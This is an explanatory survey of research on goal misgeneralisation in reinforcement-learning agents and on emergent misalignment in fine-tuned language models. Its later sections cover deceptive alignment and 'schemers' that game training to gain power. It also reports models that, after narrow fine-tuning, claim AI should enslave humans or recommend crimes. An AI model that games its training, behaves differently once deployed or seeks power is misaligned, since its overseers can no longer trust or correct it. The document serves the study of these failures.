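When Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a failure of capability, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. It also did less harm, since the stuck agent got about zero reward, whereas it kept losing reward when it followed the anti-expert. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that better planning can fix incompetence but make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

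A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from poor generalisation. If the designers of CoinRun had wanted the character to collect coins but rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the error would have been in the reward. In the actual experiment the reward was correct, but the agent missed much of it once the coin had moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together, if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

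Langosco and colleagues make the distinction between a wrong goal and incompetence formal by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R. Each goal has a prior probability η(R) and gives the path a probability, assuming the agent is pursuing that goal. The second sum runs over "devices" d, which are fixed rules of behaviour that need not aim at anything. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward and the first sum is, on average, larger than the second. In a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to where its goal used to be, and 7% to one that got stuck. The sums are too hard to calculate in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that the definition never formally specifies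 what counts as low reward.

Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or prompting would be enough for it to do so. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal. In this sense, an agent "prefers" one object to another if it usually goes to the first.

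Several goals can fit the same behaviour, so researchers need extra tests to choose between them. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so "move right" is the better description. But their training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and they hardly changed when a coin was visible, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same experience.

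### How rare can the corrective levels be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how often training must include levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be perfect for the proxy goal but not for the intended goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops some small margin ε short of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing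 and training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may never correct the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as high as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum misses at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε in any new mix of the same levels, however rare some of them were in training.

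They tested this in three maze games with a mouse as the agent. In Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues had used in another form, only opening chests earns reward, and each chest takes one key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it paid to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The last column gives the approximate proportion of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to produce the intended behaviour:

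| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Proportion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

One kind of adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A stronger kind also edits those levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest combination, which edited levels and calculated the highest possible reward exactly, worked well in all three games at every proportion tested above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

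Outside such simple games, researchers usually can't calculate the highest possible reward, so the practical methods instead used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate makes its regret look small, and the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. That seems to be why editing with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, where an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance when there are few chests. An adversary also can't help if it never finds a distinguishing level. When the training mix contained none, the method worked only if its edits could create them.

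The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but it needs a correct reward in the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about. The theorem about ordinary training also shows only that it can end in the proxy goal, not that it will. Similarly, a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive bias.

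### What agents pursue after one or two goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias by training many agents with different histories. Each agent moved through small random mazes, which it saw as images, and was rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape. The 12 goal objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red and blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using each of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis covered all 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two.

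The researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which object it reached first, if either. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores imply that it chooses A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in an average of 89.73% of held-out pairs. The average covers almost all of a larger set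 of 298 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

Agents trained on one goal usually generalised more by shape than by colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Of the shapes and colours, the cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

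Preferences learned early in training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

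### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. It describes each agent by ten hidden numbers, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A table S, which is the same for all agents, converts these numbers into a value for each feature. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

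P(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then imitates training. All agents start with the same hidden numbers. For each stage, the model changes them in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where p is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The function h is largest when p is 1/2, so the second term keeps p below 1 and represents imperfect training. The rate at which J changes with p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since p = e^v/(1 + e^v), this equals 1 − τv, so J stops rising when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a success rate of 81%.

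Without a second object in the maze, every step for a given goal changes w in the same direction. A completed stage therefore makes the smallest change to w that brings the goal's value to 1/τ. If w starts at zero, training on a goal g gives any object x the value

(1/τ) × k(x, g) / k(g, g),

where k adds up the similarities between the features of x and those of g, as given by the table SSᵀ. This has the same form as a kernel's prediction from a single observation. The model is thus a resemblance learner whose similarity measure comes from the agents' behaviour.

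In the fitted table, a feature's similarity to itself measures how strongly it drives generalisation. It is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. We can use the table to follow four training histories, if we start every value at 0 and let each stage finish:

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
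| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

These values match what Brown and Young observed. Crosses are a strong feature, so they account for two thirds of the value of a red cross, while diamonds account for less than half the value of a red diamond. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, mostly because it is red. The second stage adds only 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross ends with much less value than it would have had alone. The diamond keeps almost all its value because the second stage gives the agent little reason to change it.

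Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of the 298 agents. They compared the result with simpler versions of the model. The loss measures the gap between predicted and observed frequencies and would be 0 for perfect predictions:

| Version | Loss | More popular object predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 87.1% |
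| No similarity between different features | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could achieve a loss below 0.125, so the full model makes about nine tenths of the improvement over equal probabilities possible for such a model. Its loss was only slightly higher, at 0.153, on training histories left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, its loss on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of equal probabilities. It was less accurate at predicting relative preferences alone. If we leave out attempts in which an agent reached neither object, it predicted the more popular object 79.0% of the time.

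This is good evidence that training history shapes goals in a regular way, at least in these mazes. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one task. They also ran each training history only once, so some of the differences between agents could be due to chance.

### Four explanations for the choice of proxy

An agent might learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is simpler to describe, has features that are easier to perceive, is more like the agent's past goals, or was learned earlier. In many experiments, more than one of these explanations predicts the same result. For example, in CoinRun, "move right" is a short rule, it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin, and an agent could easily learn it first.

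*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence about simplicity, because the researchers measured it. They trained agents on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner. In 40% of training levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents tended to learn in stages. They first moved up or left at random, then went to the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on a shortest path, and finally went straight to the cheese.

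Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a larger share of nearby weight settings perform almost as well. Its average over 25 agents was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. In their theory of an idealised Bayesian learner, a simpler policy with more regret beats a more complex one with less as long as

δλ > (n / log n) × δG,

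where δλ is the difference in complexity, δG is the difference in regret and n is the number of attempts the learner has seen. The difference in complexity between the last two stages is about 203. If going to the corner cost 0.05 in average reward, the learner would prefer it for about 43,000 attempts. If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, the cost would be about 0.005, and the preference would last for about 530,000. This would help to explain why rare distinguishing levels fail to correct a proxy, although nobody has proved that ordinary training follows the theory.

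The experiment supports simplicity as an explanation, but the agent also learned the simpler policy first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of order. An agent can also learn a cruder goal first for reasons that have little to do with simplicity. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its early experience didn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". It then became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some only after a long period with almost no reward.

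Brown and Young's agents with one goal help to separate the effect of ease of perception from that of description length. "Reach crosses" and "reach red things" are about equally short rules, and both earn full reward when the goal is a red cross, yet the agents favoured crosses. The weak effect of black also makes sense if black objects are hard to tell from black walls. Description length doesn't clearly explain the Keys and Chests result either, since "collect keys" isn't obviously shorter than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to collect keys because this gave them more frequent feedback.

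The features a network detects most easily may not match human categories. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young found. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. A network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would respond to a green line and could miss a red one.

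To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. The strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. So part of what looked like a choice between colour and shape was a choice between colour channels. That choice varied between agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes. Ease of perception can therefore narrow down the likely proxies, but it doesn't determine which one a particular agent learns.

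The best evidence for the influence of past goals comes from agents whose last goal was the same. An agent trained only on a red cross and one trained first on a red diamond valued crosses very differently. The cross was the easiest feature to learn from, but the second agent had already been trained on a red goal before it was trained on the cross. Description length and ease of perception can't explain the difference, because both agents had the same possible rules and equally visible features in the final task. Across all the agents, the model that used only the last goal also did clearly worse than the one that used the whole history.

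Resemblance to past goals is only part of that influence, because the blue diamond kept its value even when the next goal was a red cross, which shares neither feature. Testing whether learning a goal earlier matters in itself requires comparing agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. Brown and Young found strong effects of order when the goals had a feature in common, but not when they didn't. Even then, ignoring order raised the model's loss only from 0.151 to 0.153, so for these agents, which goals they had trained on mattered much more than the order. In Cheese in the Corner, a similar test would train agents first with the cheese anywhere, then with the cheese only in the corner. If they still went to the cheese when it moved, the earlier goal would have persisted even though going to the corner is simpler.

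## When narrow training changes a language model broadly

Brown and Young's agents acquired their preferences from one or two training goals, but a language model has already learned to predict a huge amount of human text before fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning it on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. When the new answers are harmful, researchers call this emergent misalignment.

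### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and describe it in a later journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for new programming requests more than 80% of the time.

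The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations to commit crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

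Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. In the third and most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models also gave almost no misaligned answers, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. They distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers cover many subjects and don't serve any one goal.

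The safety training that companies give their models isn't the cause either. A model without it also became misaligned, although the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task to get answers other than code.

### How widely the effect replicates

The 20% rate depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers selected their eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently when trained on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

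Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set of advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did. They also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, so Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold may apply only to some kinds of data.

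The effect also occurs in more recent open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B (Li, Dai and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). But it can depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent reversal was due to a difference in the length of the answers.

### Is the broad change simpler?

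A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, since both rules fit the training data. In 2026 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions of this kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning reaches the broad one by default. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the broad solution is easier for the model.

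One way for a solution to be easier is to need a smaller change in the weights. Suppose fine-tuning can change two weights that both start at 0. The weight w₁ multiplies a feature that has the value a in every answer. The weight w₂ multiplies a feature that has the value b in medical answers and 0 in all others. Training on bad medical advice requires

w₁a + w₂b = 1.

If a is 3 and b is 1, we can fit the data by setting w₁ to 1/3 or by setting w₂ to 1, so the broad solution needs a change only a third as large. The smallest change of all uses both weights. Its effect on non-medical answers is

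w₁a = a²/(a² + b²),

which is 90% of its effect on medical answers. If b is 9 instead, the narrow solution needs the smaller change, and the effect on other answers falls to 10%.

In ordinary English, "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", whatever the values of a and b. But the size of a change in the weights depends on which features the model already has and how strong they are, so a small change is not the same thing as a simple hypothesis. Description length depends on the choice of language in much the same way.

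The broad change also takes few numbers to specify. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 5,120 rows and columns, this requires choosing 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. Such a small edit can change so many answers only because the model already contains most of what it needs to produce them. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the broad solution is accessible from the trained model, but describing it without the model would require a very long program.

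The formula a²/(a² + b²) also has the form of a kernel method's prediction from one observation. So if "simple" means a small change in the weights, simplicity and resemblance give the same explanation here, as they do in kernel methods.

Experiments support the claim that the broad solution is easier, with some qualifications. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and found none that reduced broad misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that as learning within the training subject increased, so did its spread to another subject, and that this relationship was nearly the same across model families and sizes. However, training only the last three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread. Models can therefore learn the narrow solution, and which solution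 is easier depends partly on which weights training can change.

The order of learning seems to be only limited evidence against simplicity, because a broad change can begin long before it is large enough to detect. In Cheese in the Corner, agents learned the simpler policy first, but Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned to write insecure code before they became detectably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Wang and colleagues, however, found an internal sign of misalignment in models trained on data with only 5% bad answers, even though those models gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

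A solution might also be easier to reach if the loss is unusually flat in its direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this flatness in a model with 14 billion parameters. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, while in an unusually flat, or degenerate, direction it rises with a higher power. In the directions associated with misalignment, the power was 2.00, the same as in random directions, and the curvature was about seven times as high as in random ones. In this model, at least, flatness doesn't explain why training moves towards the broad solution.

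### Characters learned from text

The main rival explanation is based on the characters a model learns from human text. To predict that text, a model has to learn how careful experts, sarcastic reviewers, fictional villains and many other kinds of speaker write. Researchers call such a character a persona when a model reproduces it. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers. Those personas have other traits too, so the model also changes on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. This is a form of resemblance bias, since the training examples resemble the speech of a character the model already knows.

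To test the idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad answers. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

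Several other features had similar effects, many of them related to sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different data also misbehaved in different ways. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of characters better than a single evil one.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified persona directions by giving the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful, and recording how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4%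 of the time.

The second result is good evidence that the model already had what it needed to behave badly. The first is less informative, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

Harmless training data provide a better test, since they contain no bad behaviour to extend. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Dubiński and colleagues describe later work in which Betley and other colleagues trained a model on 90 answers that matched harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model behaved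 normally until a question asked for that format, when it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity a model adopted.

These models can't have learned the rule "give bad answers", because their training answers weren't bad. The persona explanation accounts well for the biographical facts, because each fact fits many people but together they fit very few. It accounts less well for the recorder solos, because a taste for them isn't obviously linked to any particular harmful character.

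### Resemblance to the training examples

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads according to how closely a new question resembles the training data, not because models acquire a general evil persona. They recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 varied prompts and measured how far it was, for each prompt, from the average activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

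They also rewrote training data in a different format without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by about half on average. This fits their explanation, because the test questions looked more like requests for advice than like code.

Li and colleagues' comparison with an actual evil persona is less conclusive. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models. But the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. They have good evidence that nearness matters, but a persona could also be stronger in some contexts than in others. Nearness alone also doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code talks about enslaving humans, rather than making careless mistakes in its other answers.

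### The same answers in a different context

Researchers can test these explanations by keeping the training answers the same and changing what comes before them. Tan and colleagues first did this with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They call this method inoculation prompting.

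They then applied it to emergent misalignment. Adding an instruction during training only that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and even on the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed.

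A calculation with invented numbers shows why the persona explanation predicts this. Suppose the odds of a malicious character against a helpful one start at 1 to 10,000, and the malicious character is 50 times as likely to write insecure code without a warning. Three such answers multiply the odds by 125,000, which makes the malicious character 12.5 times as probable. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would write it, so the answers leave the odds almost unchanged. Fine-tuning rewards the same differences in probability, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

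We would expect the same result if training favours small changes to the weights. Tan and colleagues suggest that the added instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, so its weights need to change less. The instruction should make no difference if training favours short rules about the answers alone, because the answers are the same with or without it.

What happens afterwards separates the explanations better. Dubiński and colleagues found that several methods of preventing misalignment had only confined it to contexts like those in training:

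| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with cues from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The cue was a request to answer in the form of code, except in the last row, where the prompt mentioned preparing a class. So the original control for legitimate purposes did not completely remove the effect, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching cue. Nadaf's smaller model didn't reproduce the contrast, and gave slightly more misaligned answers after training on the teaching version than on the original.

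The cues didn't always make sense as instructions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the biographical answers with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. If the models had chosen the character that best suited the instruction, the second instruction should have kept the persona away. Resemblance to the training context predicts the persona's return, because the two instructions share most of their words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that internal similarity to the training context predicts which prompts bring back suppressed behaviour, and predicts this better than similarity of wording does.

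But it also matters who appears to be speaking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad financial advice in a model's prompt, without any fine-tuning. When the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32.4% of the scored answers to new questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. This favours the persona explanation, although learning from a prompt may work differently from learning through fine-tuning.

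In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, which also influences its other personas. Behaviour trained in a context close to the default should therefore spread widely, while behaviour trained under an unusual persona should stay with that persona. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, in 15 contexts. The more the original model's internal activity in a context differed from its activity in the default, the more the behaviour stayed in that context. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one type of model and 0.59 for the other.

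They also reduced the distance by training a playful persona to respond more like the default before teaching the model to flatter users under that persona. The gap between the rate of flattery in the training context and the average rate elsewhere fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. For mentions of goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default explains only part of how far a behaviour spreads.

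## Can simplicity predict the goals of advanced AI systems?

Experiments on fine-tuning reveal what particular training data did to a particular model. Some AI safety researchers also want to predict what goals training will give to systems that nobody has built yet. One of their arguments relies on simplicity:

1. Training favours simple solutions over complex ones that earn the same reward.
2. Several goals lead to the same good behaviour in training.
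3. Some of the unintended goals are simpler than the intended one.
4. Training therefore tends to produce systems with unintended goals.

CoinRun seems to fit the argument, since the agent learned to move right, which looks simpler than getting the coin. But the conclusion depends on the third premise, because if the intended goal were the simplest, the first two premises would lead us to expect the system to learn that goal.

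### Proxies and schemers

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered networks that search internally for whatever scores highest on some objective. Training selects a network for its behaviour, so any objective that produces the right behaviour in training could survive. Natural selection likewise favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal would need a great deal of knowledge to work out how each action affects its descendants. Avoiding pain takes much less knowledge and usually has similar results.

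Their most worrying case was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly while its developers train and evaluate it, then very differently once they deploy it. Carlsmith (2023) examines this possibility at length in *Scheming AIs*. He calls AI systems "training-gamers" if they understand their own training process and aim for reward. "Schemers" are training-gamers that do this to gain power later, for themselves or other AI systems.

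Doing well in training could help a system gain power, whatever its final goal. A schemer can therefore have almost any final goal, including a very simple one. A system that isn't scheming does well only if its goal is close to what training rewards, and such a goal may take longer to specify. This gives a version of the third premise, in which schemers have the simpler goals.

Carlsmith himself doubts that the difference in simplicity matters much. A capable model already represents a vast number of concepts, so specifying a goal only requires pointing to one of them. Suppose a model has 2⁴⁰ concepts, or about a trillion. A 40-bit label can pick out any of them, so choosing the simplest goal saves at most 40 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the 16 trillion bits needed to store a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each.

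Whether a 40-bit difference matters depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Under Solomonoff's weights, it gives the shorter program about a trillion times the weight of the longer one, however long their shared part is. If training's preference for simplicity is much weaker, or if training settles on the first goal that works, 40 bits might make no difference. Mingard and colleagues could measure this preference fully only in very small networks.

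Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer also has to reason that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and to notice when this stops being true. In training, the answer is always to earn the reward, so this reasoning has no use there. It may fade or never develop, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. A schemer can therefore be more complex overall than a reward-seeker even if its goal is simpler.

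### Counting goals

A separate argument uses the number of goals instead of their simplicity. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives its general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to schemers, the argument is that many goals would lead a system to scheme and earn high reward, while few would lead it to earn high reward honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer.

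Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks never generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but an overfitted network can give almost any answers on that data. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

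They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Only a minuscule share of these functions get even half of the remaining problems right. This is the no-free-lunch count on a larger scale, yet the network generalised.

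The network could also have learned a function that does badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on test data, although many of the bad solutions had weights close to the weights it found.

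Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A die has six faces, which suggests a probability of 1/6 for each. But if we treat every orientation as equally likely, we should expect dice to come to rest on their edges and corners, which they almost never do.

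### Counting programs or weights instead

Defenders of counting arguments can reply that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Training adjusts weights, and many settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a computer reads a string of 100 bits, runs the program at the start, and ignores the rest. A given 20-bit program is at the start of 2⁸⁰ possible strings, and a given 30-bit program is at the start of 2⁷⁰. If every string is equally likely, the computer is 1,024 times as likely to run the shorter program as the longer one.

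This count correctly favours generalisation in the addition example. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, while a program that adds numbers might take a few hundred. If the strings are long enough, those that encode a program for addition vastly outnumber those that encode a list of memorised answers.

But the counting argument has become a simplicity argument. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify and each unintended goal takes 30, then 1,024 unintended goals together have the same weight as the intended one. If every goal takes 20 bits, two unintended goals outweigh it. We therefore can't infer much from the number of unintended goals without knowing how long their descriptions are.

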